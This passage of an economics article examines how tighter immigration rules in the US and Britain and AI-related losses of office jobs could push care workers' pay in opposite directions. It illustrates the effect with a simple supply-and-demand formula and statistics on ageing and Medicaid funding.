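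American law has long offered immigrants few routes into such work. The H-2B visa covers only temporary and seasonal jobs, which excludes most home care, and the green card category for less-skilled workers is limited to 10,000 a year. Many carers therefore arrived as relatives, refugees or asylum seekers, or without permission. In 2025 the government restricted several of these routes and moved to end temporary protection for large groups, including Venezuelans and Haitians. Axios notes that other reports link a large drop in immigration to slower job growth.

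Britain had a more direct route, a care worker visa that opened in 2022. In July 2025 the government closed it to new recruits from abroad and limited most skilled worker visas to graduate-level jobs. Care homes lost their main source of workers from overseas, though they could still hire some migrants already in the country.

A simple formula shows how a shortage could raise pay:

change in pay = (m − n)/(d + s)

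Here m is the percentage of the workforce lost through lower migration, and n is the percentage gained from elsewhere, such as offices. The letter d measures how strongly employers respond to pay, and s measures how strongly workers do. If the number of non-citizens in American home care fell by a third, the workforce would lose about 147,000 people, or 4.7 per cent. With d at 0.5 and s at 1, pay would rise by about 3 per cent, or 50 cents an hour.

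About 147,000 former clerks would have to move into care work to cancel the rise in carers' pay, roughly a fifth of the 752,100 office and administrative jobs that BLS expects to disappear by 2035. Many of those jobs will disappear when someone retires, so the number of clerks who move into care could be much smaller. The calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that AI and migration policy could have effects of similar size on carers' pay, in opposite directions.

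Ageing makes a shortage more likely. PHI cites projections that the United States will have 12 people aged 18 to 64 for each person aged 85 or over in 2060, down from 31 in 2022. Care can expand while pay rises. Between 2014 and 2024, the number of home care workers more than doubled and their median hourly wage rose by 28 per cent after inflation, from $13.07 to $16.77.

Public money paid for much of that increase, and a lack of it could limit the next one. Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, provides 68 per cent of spending on care at home and in the community. If its budget stays fixed and an hour of care costs 3 per cent more, it can buy about 3 per cent fewer hours. PHI expects federal cuts passed in July 2025 to make recruitment harder. British councils, which fund much of the country's social care, face a similar trade-off. A shortage could therefore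 lead to longer waits and more unpaid work by relatives, including former clerks who stay at home to look after a parent.

A shortage of migrant workers could also affect the top tier. Earlier research that Cortés and colleagues cite found that low-skilled immigration helped women enter jobs that reward long hours, because it made household help easier to hire. With fewer nannies available, some professional women might have to work less even if AI did not affect their jobs.

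Sassen attributed low pay partly to migrant women's weak position, which not all former clerks would share. A British care worker on a sponsored visa risks her right to stay if she loses her job, while a citizen can complain about unpaid travel time without that fear. But citizens who work alone in private homes are also hard to organise, and a woman who has just lost an office job may not feel able to refuse $16.78 an hour.
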